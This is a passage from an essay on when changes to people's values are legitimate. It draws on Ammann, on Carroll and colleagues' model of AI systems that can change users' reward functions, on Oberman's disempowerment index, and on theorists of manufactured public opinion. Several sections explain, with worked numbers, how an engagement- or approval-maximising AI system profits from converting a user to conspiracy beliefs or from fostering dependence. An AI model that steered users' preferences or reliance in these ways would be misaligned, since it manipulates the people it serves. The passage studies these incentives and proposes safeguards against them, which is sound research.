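Under this test, a change is legitimate if and only if the person adopted the new value because she recognised good reasons for it, and would not have adopted it if there had been no such reasons. Maya's classes would probably not have made her love music with no merit, but Leo's flatmate could have used her drug to make him love a meaningless noise. Ruth would have stopped if she had found that the scriptures were a forgery, whereas Simon's hosts could have taught him almost any creed.

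Judging value change by whether reasons moved the target fits Callard's account well, because she treats aspiration as a kind of learning about value. It is the counterpart of Klenk's definition of manipulation, which depends on whether the influencer cared about revealing reasons.

One test for manipulation is whether the same process could just as easily have produced the opposite value. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which a persuasive chatbot tried to make people's moral judgements stricter in one condition and more lenient in another, with a control condition for comparison. Short conversations shifted people's moral values in the intended direction, and the shifts lasted. If a chatbot can make people either stricter or more lenient about the same conduct, depending on its instructions, then the merits of strictness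 explain little of the change. This evidence is not decisive, because a good barrister can also argue either side using genuine reasons. It would help to know what the participants would have concluded after hearing both sides.

The barrister's skill suggests a case of manipulation that the test wrongly counts as legitimate. A group invites a lonely student to stay and, late into the night for a month, gives her only sound arguments against eating meat, while keeping her away from anyone who might disagree. She changes her mind because of the arguments, and she would have rejected bad ones. But she never had a chance to find out whether the other side could answer them.

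A test that requires value changes to depend on reasons rejects many legitimate ones. Reasons may never require anyone to love a particular person, and an antidepressant can make a patient care about her friends again without giving her an argument for doing so.

As with theories that base autonomy on tracking good reasons, someone has to decide which reasons are good. An atheist investigator might think nothing supports Ruth's creed and fail her along with Simon. A safer test is whether a person's values would have responded to evidence and objections she could understand, without requiring that she reach the right answer. Ruth then passes and Simon fails, whether or not the creed is true. The drawback is that someone who responds carefully to poor evidence also passes.

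### Whether the person could notice, question, leave and reverse it

The remaining test is whether the person had control. A change is legitimate if and only if, throughout the process, the person could notice that it was changing her, question it, leave, and reverse what it had done. Leo could not notice the change. Simon noticed, but he was too tired and isolated to question much, and leaving would have meant abandoning the only people he still trusted.

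Ammann gives a similar account of legitimacy in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*. She holds that a change is illegitimate when something removes or significantly impedes a person's ability to determine the process for herself and correct its course. Legitimacy therefore depends on how the change came about, and she allows that it may come in degrees. Two of her examples resemble the cases of Maya and Leo, with jazz in place of opera and a cult in place of the flatmate. In a third, Finley had no opinion about jazz until recommendation software showed them video after video about it, and now goes to concerts and reads books on the subject. Finley did not set out to learn about jazz, and the software served the company's interests, but Finley could have closed the page at any time. Ammann finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

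Being able to leave a process doesn't make the resulting value change legitimate if the process works by making people unlikely to leave. A betting app might explain how it keeps people playing and clearly display a "close my account" button. If its designers have tuned the near-misses and bonuses well enough, a man can read the explanation, see the button, and still come to care more about betting than about anything else. A test based on whether he was informed and could leave would wrongly count this change as legitimate, unless "could leave" requires more than access to the button.

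Requiring value changes to be reversible would wrongly rule out many ordinary ones. A man who discovers that his closest friend has lied to him for years cannot go back to trusting him, and parents cannot go back to not having had a child. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended making large changes gradual and revocable where possible, for example by living together before marrying. This is good advice about how to choose, but it would be odd to say that couples who skipped this step had changed their values illegitimately.

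People who replied to Ammann online raised a harder case, in which someone who expects to change for the worse freely signs a contract that limits what he can do later. His later self may disagree bitterly and be unable to undo it. In Parfit's example, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit land and fears that wealth will corrupt him. He signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he tells her to regard him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals.

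Ammann's criterion gives no clear answer here, because it does not specify whether the earlier or the later self determines and corrects the process. The nobleman's document restricts what he can do with his land but not what he can value, so he can still become a conservative and say so. If he had taken a drug to keep himself a socialist for life, he would have prevented his later self from learning anything that might change his mind. That seems much closer to illegitimate interference with his values, even though he would have done it to himself.

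Another commenter compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. A person might endorse such a change both now and after learning much more, even though she could not interrupt it. The commenter would call this change illegitimate but acceptable. Ammann conceded that her criterion will sometimes rule out good changes, such as using a magic button to turn everyone in the world against war. She would keep the criterion anyway because she thinks giving it up risks far worse outcomes.

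### The value change problem

Ammann developed this account as part of an argument about AI, which she summarises in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. It has three premises:

1. Human values are malleable rather than fixed.
2. Some changes in values are legitimate and others are not.
3. AI systems can affect how people's values change, and are increasingly able to do so.

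She concludes that designers of AI systems must make sure the systems neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. She calls this the value change problem.

Ammann's main argument that values can change is that people have limited minds and keep meeting situations they have never considered, so they have to form an attitude to them for the first time. One objection is that only superficial values change, while the deep ones that explain them stay fixed. For example, someone who loses interest in a yellow box when she learns that it contains no chocolates has not changed deeply, because she only ever wanted the chocolate. Ammann replies that one can always invent a deeper value to explain a change, moving from chocolate to tasty food and then to pleasure, and a theory that can explain every possible change this way explains very little. If the objection were right,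 Strawson's dilemma would be harmless, since nobody would ever need to acquire a fundamentally new value.

A system risks causing illegitimate change when it can influence what it is trying to predict. Ammann borrows the idea of performative power from Moritz Hardt and his colleagues, who use it to measure how much a firm can change the behaviour of people on its platform. A firm with little of this power can only learn from past behaviour, while one with a lot can steer people towards behaviour that suits the firm. Ammann's example is an assistant that narrows someone's tastes until he always asks for a burger and fries. Suppose that at first he orders a burger on 60% of evenings and something unpredictable on the rest. If the assistant always guesses "burger", it is right 60% of the time. If its suggestions raise that share to 95%, the same guess is right 95% of the time, even though the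 assistant has learned nothing more about him.

A commenter on Ammann's argument objected that systems do not always gain from making people more predictable. Many recommendation systems choose whatever is most likely to get a click now, and clickbait may make a person less predictable later. The commenter distinguished these accidental side effects from influence that a system learns because it helps the system meet its objective over many steps. Ammann largely agreed, and added that some of the pressure comes from the commercial setting.

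The commenter also pointed out that the problem would remain even if every firm were benevolent, because someone would still have to specify which changes are legitimate. The five tests would therefore still be necessary even if firms had better motives.

The danger of preventing legitimate change gets less attention, perhaps because the people it harms see nothing to complain about. Ammann explains it through what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse. Values guide attention, and a precise measure of a value guides it more narrowly. A university that judges students by their average grade will notice differences in grades and tend to overlook curiosity or wisdom. It then has few chances to discover that grades leave out something it cares about, and the measure gradually replaces the value it was meant to represent.

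Software can strengthen this effect. A manager who reads job applications may realise halfway through that she wants a different sort of person from the one she advertised for. A program that ranks applicants by the original criteria will do so more consistently than she would, but nobody will realise this. An assistant that recommends hobbies to fit a person's existing tastes would never have suggested an opera class to Maya. Ammann accepts that measures are useful for comparing people and passing on information, and does not want to abolish them.

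Strict safeguards against illegitimate change can also prevent legitimate change. The commenter proposed judging an AI system's actions by the values a person would have had without the system, and called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". This baseline guards against a system that makes people approve of whatever it does. But if Maya's teacher had been software, she would still find opera tedious without it, and by those values every evening at the opera would be a waste. The commenter acknowledged that the proposal might block beneficial changes, but defended it as a way to limit the worst outcomes.

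Ammann thinks that preventing legitimate change can wrong people even if they never notice. She appeals partly to Mill's argument that people should protect their ability to change their minds because they have often been wrong about what matters. The trained country commits the more obvious wrong when its schools give pupils their values, but it also prevents legitimate change by banning foreign news, which keeps adults from outgrowing those values.

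Friends and relatives can also interfere with how a person changes, for instance when a man tries to stop his girlfriend from accepting a scholarship because he fears that university will change her. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argues that we have a moral duty not to interfere when people autonomously choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, think that Akhlaghi has noticed something true and important, but that the special right he bases on it only obscures it.

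### Combining the tests

The tests about reasons and control each catch some cases that the other misses. The student who heard only one side passes on reasons but fails on control, because she could not seek out the other side. The gambler passes on control, because he could see how the app worked and had a way to quit, but no good reason explains why he came to care so much about betting. It is hard to think of someone who passes both tests but whom most people would call manipulated. Someone who fails both, as Leo and Simon do, has a strong claim to have been wronged, unless they agreed beforehand to a process that would temporarily suspend their control.

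Requiring a change to pass both the reasons test and the control test would be too strict, since falling in love and taking antidepressants would fail the reasons test. When a change passes only the control test, it helps to ask whether the person would mind learning exactly how it came about. Most couples would not mind a full account of how they came to love each other, but a gambler might well mind seeing the game designers' notes on which near-misses kept him playing. Approval from someone who hasn't been told how they were changed is almost no evidence of legitimacy, because people approve of nearly any successful change afterwards.

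*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs that chatbots are distorting users' values in real conversations. It counts a change as genuine moral learning, rather than distortion, if the user reflects on the chatbot's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents their own values. It also excludes cases where correcting a factual mistake naturally leads someone to revise a value. These rules are sensible, but someone applying them sees only what the user writes. A user whom a chatbot had skilfully manipulated might write much the same things as one who had learned something.

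The table applies the four more useful tests to cases on which they disagree or are hard to apply.

| Change | Consent beforehand | Approval after disclosure | Good reasons explain it | Could notice, question, leave and reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A couple grow to love each other | No, because there was no moment to ask | Usually | Only in part | Yes, except for reversing it |
| A patient takes antidepressants | Yes, if well informed | Usually | No | Mostly |
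| Finley comes to love jazz | No | Uncertain | In part | In part |
| A child in the open country learns fair play | No | Probably | Largely | Can question it, but not leave |
| A child in the trained country learns gratitude to the ruler | No | Probably | No | No |
| A woman's values change through dementia | No | She may not understand the disclosure | No | No |

An investigator can distinguish the two classrooms by asking what would happen if the lesson were mistaken, though not by measuring the pupils' approval. In the open country, a child who asks why cheating is wrong gets an answer, and may reject it if it is a bad one. In the trained country, a child who asks whether the rain had something to do with the harvest gets into trouble. Bernard Williams developed a related test for people's belief in their rulers. These tests don't determine how much a school may shape children who are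 too young to weigh reasons, and even good schools teach kindness well before they can justify it to the children.

Dementia is a harder case because no one caused the change. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) asks whether people who make choices for someone with advanced dementia should consider her former values, or only her present and future perspective. For example, a lifelong vegetarian might now ask for bacon every morning. Her illness changed her without giving her reasons or a chance to resist, so the tests give the same result for her as for Leo, which suggests that her former values still count for something. But if the illness has made her a different person, as some readings of transformative experience imply, then holding her to those values would impose another person's values on her. Leo can also learn what happened to him and decide what to do about it,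 which someone with advanced dementia may be unable to do.

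## Mathematical models of influence on preferences

Ammann's burger-recommending assistant made a man easier to predict by narrowing his tastes. Standard models of decision-making cannot represent this change because they score every action by one fixed set of preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) introduces a model in which the preferences used for scoring can change, including as a result of the system's own actions. Researchers can use it to calculate when a system would benefit from changing someone's preferences.

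### A decision process with a changing judge

Engineers often describe repeated choice as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in and a set of actions. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function assigns a number to each step. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total reward. For a chess program, the reward might be 1 for a win, and the program's moves cannot change how much a win is worth.

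Carroll and colleagues add the person. Their dynamic-reward decision process has five parts:

- the states of the outside world;
- the person's possible cognitive states, which include anything that affects how he rates what the system does, such as his preferences, beliefs and moods;
- the system's actions;
- a transition rule for the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state, both of which can depend on the action; and
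- a separate reward function for each cognitive state.

Each reward function can rate every step, including those taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. A sober man, for example, has views about what his friends should let him do when he is drunk. A policy therefore has a separate total reward for each cognitive state the person could be in. The process is normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

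### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His ratings are:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracist Bob | −100 | +100 |

Over three steps, natural Bob rates constant inaction at 30 and constant conspiracy content at −300. Conspiracist Bob rates constant inaction at −300 and constant conspiracy content at 300. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

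Now suppose the system maximises satisfaction in the moment, with each step rated by Bob as he is at that step. Recommendation software that maximises clicks over a long period does roughly this, since each click expresses the user's current tastes. If Bob starts in his natural state, the first video costs 100 and each later one earns 100. Over H steps, the totals are:

always show conspiracy content = −100 + 100 × (H − 1)

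always do nothing = 10 × H

Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and conspiracy content scores 0. Over three steps, conspiracy content scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, and the gap grows by 90 with each further step. A system that plans more than two steps ahead therefore does best by converting Bob, even though he would have hated this before the system influenced him.

Carroll and colleagues prove that the result holds beyond these particular numbers, for a class of cases with two reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. If the person's long-run average satisfaction can be higher after the change than it could be without it, then the change is always worthwhile over a long enough horizon. The ruler of the trained country is in this position, since a few years of complaints would be followed by a lifetime of gratitude.

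Even if conspiracist Bob really is that satisfied, that justifies the system in converting him only if satisfaction can be added up over time and compared between one self and another. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Natural Bob also can't protect himself by reporting a bigger objection. If he raised his −100 in proportion to the horizon, conspiracist Bob could raise his +100 in response, and the two could keep raising their numbers indefinitely.

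Another of the paper's examples is harder to defend. A person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but once influenced, he rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. He prefers inaction both before and after being influenced. Yet over two steps, influencing him and then doing nothing scores 0 + 25 = 25, while leaving him alone scores 5 + 5 = 10. The total is higher because influence makes him rate both options 20 points higher.

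Shortening the horizon removes some of these incentives and creates others. Clickbait gets a click now but disillusions the user later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will always choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

### Holding to the first preferences

One remedy is to rate every step by the preferences the person had at the start. This protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the highest-rated policy is to keep feeding him conspiracy content, and to convert him again if he returns to his natural state. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

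Relearning Bob's preferences from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept them from changing, it will learn the same ones again. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), however, suggests that rapid updating may partly prevent lock-in. It also points out that a system that learns only from past preferences gives no weight to a person's future selves. The suggestion about updating seems right for people whose preferences are still changing for other reasons, but Bob's are not.

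Using a person's initial preferences as the standard can also favor a change that the person will regret. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he does, he hates it and rates each step at −10. The assistant should still keep encouraging him for as long as he lives, according to his initial preferences.

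### The same numbers for manipulation and growth

Diana is tired, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then rates nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

Diana's states, actions, transitions and ratings match Bob's exactly, so any formula that uses only these must treat the two alike. Following such a formula means either influencing both, which gets Diana to exercise but makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, or influencing neither, which leaves Diana inactive. Carroll and colleagues do not insist that nudging Diana is right, since it may be paternalistic. Their argument requires only that the two cases could call for different answers.

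This means that even a perfect record of what Bob and Diana preferred at every moment could not show which of them had been manipulated. Real records are far from perfect. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that repeated choices of the same thing may reflect an existing preference, earlier exposure, or both. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models keep up with users' changing preferences, uses generated conversations because natural ones do not show when or why a preference changed. All 25 leading models tested chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors were evenly spread, so in practice they lean towards the earlier preferences of both Bob and Diana.

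A fair objection is that the two cases would no longer match if the model included relevant facts, such as that the videos were false or that Diana had hired the trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on missing information, but doubt that anyone could list everything relevant in advance.

The objection implies that an investigator should also collect evidence of how the preference changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), on people whose moral preferences shift over time, similarly concludes that telling legitimate changes from illegitimate ones requires knowing the mechanism. The philosophical tests of reasons and control also require such evidence. Having people rate the change itself would add less, because conspiracist Bob would presumably rate his conversion highly.

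### Eight ways to choose whose ratings count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give a system. Each amounts to a decision about which of a person's preferences should count when those preferences change over time.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Effect on natural Bob | Main failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Converts him if the horizon exceeds two steps | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
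| Final | The person at the end | Converts him, even in one step | Ignores every earlier self |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in first preferences, and can make later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person as he would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Cannot help him improve on that path, and still turns Derek into a poet |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, if the system leaves the path of his preferences unchanged | Leaves him alone | May allow little except inaction |
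| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Favours clickbait, and gives up long-term help |
| Privileged | One self that the designer picks | Depends on the choice | Someone must choose, and the policy may still push the person away from that self |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every possible self, each of whom must do at least as well as under inaction | Leaves him alone | May allow only inaction |

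Because Diana's numbers are the same, the third column describes what happens to her as well.

The final-rating objective resembles the common practice of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers. It rewards anything that wins the rater over by the end, including flattery. It is a mathematical version of judging influence by whether people approve of it afterwards, and both fail because manipulation can produce that approval.

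It can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Software that chooses one video at a time may still pick the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. If engineers keep retraining it on the results, then under mild assumptions it ends up behaving like a system that plans ahead.

The last objective, ParetoUD, does allow some influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher, and every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so an assistant may encourage either career. But a single possible self who disagrees can veto an influence. In the trained country, an adult grateful to the ruler might rate seeing a foreign newspaper as worse than seeing nothing, and the system could not then show it to her, however much she would later value having read it. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that the rule would probably often recommend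 doing nothing in real situations. Carroll and colleagues largely agree, and conclude that designers must either accept such caution or judge for themselves which influence is acceptable.

### Measuring distance from a baseline

An investigator can postpone that judgement and ask only how far a system has moved people from where they would otherwise have been. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a measure of this kind. It takes the items a person chose while using the system and values them twice, first by the preferences she developed there and then by her baseline preferences:

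distance = sum over all steps of (value by developed preferences − value by baseline preferences)

Suppose the viewer who acquired a taste for celebrity quarrels watches one such video a week for three weeks. One possible baseline is her initial preferences. Another, which the paper calls natural preference shifts, is how her preferences would have changed if the website had shown her videos at random. The numbers in this example are invented.

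| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value with the website's software | 3 | 5 | 8 | |
| Value by her initial preferences | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 |
| Value if she had seen random videos | 3 | 5 | 7 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |

The software's estimated influence on the user is 10 or 1, depending on the baseline. The estimate of 10 includes everything that happened to her in three weeks, while the estimate of 1 includes only what random videos would not have done. But a random selection reflects whatever the website stocks, so if nine in ten of its videos are about quarrels, the baseline contains most of the influence. The paper's ideal baseline is a user who could see and take in all the content at once. The paper uses random videos instead because no such user exists.

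If we replace the quarrels with arias and the website with Maya's opera teacher, the distance from her initial preferences is still 10, so the formula doesn't distinguish growth from manipulation. It also evaluates only what the person chose, so if the viewer lost her love of gardening while watching quarrels, the result would not reflect that loss.

Carroll and colleagues tested the measure on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They trained a model on the users' past choices and used it to predict how new software would change preferences before it was deployed. Software that maximised long-term engagement pushed most users towards similar tastes that made their choices more predictable. It scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for software that optimised only one step ahead. However, when the same choices were evaluated by the users' initial preferences, it scored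 −0.08, compared with 1.99.

When the training also rewarded choices that users would have valued under both baselines, engagement fell to 5.28 and the value measured by users' initial preferences rose to 6.21. Designers can therefore reduce influence by giving up some engagement, at least with simulated users in a setting built to reward manipulation. The researchers say their method will sometimes penalise harmless software, and that nobody should want a system that keeps preferences static.

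Experiments with people also need a baseline. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares talking with a model to reading a static flip card, so it measures the effect of conversation beyond that of reading.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran's bounded-influence constraint limits how far a person's expected preferences under the system can be from those under a baseline policy. It measures this gap week by week or step by step, and sets a budget for the sum of the gaps and a maximum for any single gap. With a budget of 5, the website's software would fail when compared with the viewer's initial preferences but pass when compared with the random-video baseline. The constraint would stop the man who took a long series of corrupting pills, because each pill widens the gap.

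Kanwal and Tran intend the formula's maximum to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap, so a system could open the whole permitted gap in one step. Adding up the gaps also gives lasting changes a lot of weight. If gaps are counted weekly, a shift of 1 that lasts a year adds 52 to the total, while a shift of 5 that lasts a fortnight adds 10, so a modest but permanent love of opera could use up more of the permitted total than a brief craze for betting. And because the formula compares averages, it would not detect a system that was equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes.

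They let the baseline vary with the setting, so it might be minimal intervention for a news feed and a human tutor for teaching software. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's preferences are already developing under discrimination, addiction or violence. Measured against no intervention, an assistant that repeated the ruler's lessons to adults in the trained country might score close to zero, while one that told them about the rainfall records might score very high.

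The reflective-endorsement constraint measures how dissatisfied a person is with the whole course of events, judged by the preferences she ends up with. The system passes if this dissatisfaction stays below a set limit. The constraint would catch software that leaves people regretting how they spent their evenings, but it would miss the case of Bob, the conspiracy theorist, because he has no regrets.

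A further constraint, epistemic integrity, handles Bob's case better. It requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences do not grow. If the videos are false and the trainer tells Diana the truth about exercise, the constraint distinguishes the two cases, using information that is not in the record of preferences. It does not cover the viewer's taste for quarrels, or whether it is greedy to want more than one room. Kanwal and Tran have not tested any of these constraints, and they leave the thresholds, the distance measure and the baseline for others to choose.

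### Losing control while wanting the same things

A person can also lose control of her life without any change in what she wants. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later she still wants to reach the same places, but she follows every turn and could not reconstruct the route alone.

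Oberman represents her reliance as the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. It grows when the advisor's messages encourage dependence and fades when they stop. His disempowerment index compares what she could have achieved alone at the start with what she can achieve now, judged throughout by her original goals:

index = displacement + channel loss − benevolence credit

Displacement is the harm that past advice has done to the advisee's situation. Channel loss is how much less she could now be sure of achieving if the advisor gave the worst possible advice. The credit is for advice better than that worst case.

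Suppose a person chooses each day between a hard task she values at 1 and an easy one she values at 0, and that alone she would always choose the hard one. If she follows advice 30% of the time, she can be sure of only 0.7 a day on average, so the channel loss is 0.3. If the advisor always recommends the hard task, the credit is also 0.3 and the index is zero. Someone who depends completely on a kind advisor would also score zero. Oshana, who holds that autonomy requires actual power over one's life, would want the channel loss reported separately.

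An advisor that maximises approval may have an incentive to increase people's reliance on it. In Oberman's worked example, a message that encourages dependence lowers approval by 0.1 now and slightly raises it in every later round, because people who rely on an advisor second-guess it less. The later gains from the first such message total about 0.097 in a 15-round session and about 0.102 in a 16-round session, so the message increases total approval only if the session has at least 16 rounds.

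Wiping the system's memory often enough removes this incentive, and an outside cap on reliance limits the channel loss, but neither undoes displacement. A safety check at launch does not help much, because later conversations change the reliance it measured.

The index leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, and it ignores the loss of skills through disuse. It also leaves out any drift in the person's goals, which Oberman defers to future work. It can therefore describe a driver who no longer knows the way home, but not Bob, whose goals have changed. To include him, Oberman would have to decide whether to use the goals of natural Bob or conspiracist Bob as the standard.

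## What it means for a whole population's judgements to be manufactured

Oberman's index tracks one advisee, and Carroll's formulas track one user at a time. An investigator could apply these measures to every voter in a country, find that nobody had changed much, and miss that one broadcaster had decided the election.

### How small influences add up

Suppose a million people vote on whether to build an airport, and 49% would vote yes if left alone. The only television channel favours the airport and increases each voter's chance of voting yes by 2 percentage points. This raises the expected yes vote to 51%, so the airport wins, although a researcher who interviewed any one voter at length would hardly notice the difference.

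Now suppose there is no channel, but each voter has an opinionated uncle who moves that voter's chance by 10 points, up or down with equal probability. Each person is under five times as much influence as before, but the uncles almost cancel out. If n independent sources have equal audiences and each pushes its audience by d points in a random direction, the typical net push on the population (its standard deviation) is:

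typical net push = d ÷ √n

This is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 0.01 points, for a million uncles, and 10 ÷ 2, or 5 points, for four newspapers that each reach a quarter of the voters.

When audiences are unequal, n becomes the effective number of sources, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared audience shares. A channel with 70% of the audience and thirty rivals with 1% each amount to about two sources. Channels with the same owner count as one, because their pushes are not independent. The formula also assumes that sources push in different directions, but a thousand builders who would all profit from the airport may push the same way without talking to each other.

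A source with concentrated influence can change a collective verdict, but it may use that power well. The channel might have won the vote by accurately reporting that the old airport is dangerous.

Someone can also change a group's decision without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a town has to choose between a park, houses and a car park. A third of residents rank them in that order, a third prefer houses, then the car park, then the park, and a third prefer the car park, then the park, then houses. Two-thirds therefore prefer the park to houses, two-thirds prefer houses to the car park, and two-thirds prefer the car park to the park. A chairman who wants houses can first hold a vote between the park and the car park, which the car park wins, and then one between the car park and houses, which houses win. With a different order, he could get either of the other results.

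The chairman determines the town's verdict without changing how any resident ranks the options, much as a party can change an election's result by redrawing districts. But if the local newspaper never mentions that the site could be a park, most residents will form no view about a park, and a survey will find no demand for one.

### A will made for the voters

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that most political opinion was manufactured. In *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy* (1942), he attacked the idea that voters have a definite will, which their representatives carry out.

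Schumpeter held that people think fairly clearly about things they know at first hand and can do something about. Someone who buys bad shoes soon finds out. A lawyer reads a brief critically because his work depends on it, but he does not read political claims in his newspaper that way. A voter who is wrong about foreign policy faces few personal consequences, so voters put less disciplined effort into understanding it than into a game of bridge. As a result, politicians, business interests and idealists are able "even to create the will of the people".

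Those who manufacture public judgements use the techniques of advertisers, such as repetition, pleasant associations and carefully selected facts. Schumpeter thought these techniques worked better in politics, because voters can rarely try out a war or a tariff. Smokers can try a cigarette, so a picture of a pretty girl cannot sell a bad one for ever. Schumpeter allowed that the public may eventually reach sensible opinions, but by then others may have raised and decided the most important issues.

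Schumpeter offered general observations rather than measurements. His contrast between a genuine and a manufactured will is also less sharp than it looks. In a footnote, he admits that genuine wishes result from past influences, including propaganda, and he calls them genuine only because they exist independently of present attempts to manufacture them. By that standard, a thirty-year-old in the trained country genuinely wants no more than one room, because her training ended long ago.

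His argument suggests that survey answers deserve more trust when they are about things people have experienced first-hand, such as their sleep and their journey to work. People have much less experience of the best possible life, which sets the top of the ladder in the happiness ranking.

### Wants made by those who satisfy them

Economists usually count it as a gain when people get more of what they want. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, argued that it may not be a gain if producers also created the wants. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. If the demons come on their own, it makes sense to get him the goods. But if he bred the demons himself, and getting the goods stirs them to greater effort, fewer demons might help him as much as more goods.

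Galbraith objected only to wants created by the process of satisfying them, not to wants with frivolous or even immoral origins. This process creates wants passively when people see what their neighbours have bought, and actively through advertising. He concluded that economists can no longer assume people are better off at a higher level of production than at a lower one.

The economist Friedrich Hayek replied that the conclusion does not follow. In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), he agrees that people learn nearly all their wants from others, and suggests that the innate ones may be limited to food, shelter and sex. He notes that nobody wanted novels before novels existed, and that schools deliberately give children a taste for poetry. He argues that if a want were unimportant because production created it, literature would be worthless.

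Hayek is right that a learned want, such as Maya's love of opera, can still be important. But he concedes that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. Hayek thinks no producer can, because each competes with all the others and because consumers also follow one another's example. He adds that even if each consumer heard from only one producer, the example of other consumers would soon offset that producer's pressure.

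This is plausible if people's neighbours have heard from different producers. If everyone has heard from the same one, as in the trained country, the neighbours' example strengthens the pressure. Competing producers also cancel out less of each other's influence than Hayek suggests. Makers of rival cars disagree over which car people should buy, but they all encourage people to want a car. Hardly anyone pays for advertisements that recommend wanting less and working shorter hours. Neither economist answers the empirical question of how far this shared influence changes what people want.

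### Interests and information as baselines

An investigator who says that a source changed a population's verdict needs an idea of what the verdict would otherwise have been. The political theorist Steven Lukes proposed people's real interests as the standard. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he described three dimensions of power. For example, a company may win an open dispute over pollution (the first), keep the dispute off the council's agenda (the second), or shape what people want so that they have no complaint to raise (the third).

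Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted against air pollution in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and dominated, did not act until 1962, although the company had said very little about pollution. The study is useful because the two cities had similar air but differed in how concentrated power was, though a comparison of only two cities cannot rule out other explanations.

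We can fairly safely assume that Gary's residents had an interest in breathing clean air, whatever they said at the time, but we can be much less sure that the woman in the trained country has a real interest in a second room. Lukes suggested that people's real interests are what they would choose if they could choose with relative autonomy, outside the power in question. But an investigator testing whether people are autonomous cannot start from a list of what they would autonomously choose. Lukes looked for evidence in what subordinate groups do when control over them weakens or a way out appears, as when lower-caste Indians converted to religions without castes. This evidence is better than guesswork, though people who kept quiet earlier may have been afraid rather than content.

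The political scientist John Zaller used information as the baseline instead. In *The question of elite domination of public opinion*, the epilogue to his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, he defines elite domination as leading people to hold opinions they would not hold if they were aware of the best available information and analysis. Following a leader is therefore not enough to count as being dominated, since a man who copies his doctor's opinion of a vaccine may hold the same opinion he would have reached with a medical degree.

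Zaller once had a reason to expect that much political following was harmless in this way. In a parable about Purple Land, an imaginary country, each party had science-minded experts who worked out good policies, and citizens followed the experts who shared their outlook. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) gives up the parable. He now thinks that interest groups, political intellectuals and perhaps ambitious politicians start most new party policies. These people have less reason than scientists to recommend what an informed follower would want.

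He also thinks he overstated how much elites shape opinion. Political leaders have found it hard to change Americans' hatred of taxes or fear of communism. President Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would remove him if South Vietnam fell, although polls showed no such strong feeling. Gabriel Lenz found that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when they vote, so a survey can record a manufactured opinion that hardly matters to the people who report it.

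Zaller's baseline is easier to use than Lukes's, but attentive citizens are a poor stand-in for informed ones. Among the best-informed quarter of American registered voters in a 2008 survey, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of the rest of that quarter. No obvious logic connects the two issues. Zaller suspects that people who follow politics closely absorb more of their party's package, though he admits that these data cannot rule out independent reasoning from shared values. Statistical estimates of informed opinion have to account for this problem, and they cannot settle whether it is greedy to want more.

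### Power that produces its own acceptance

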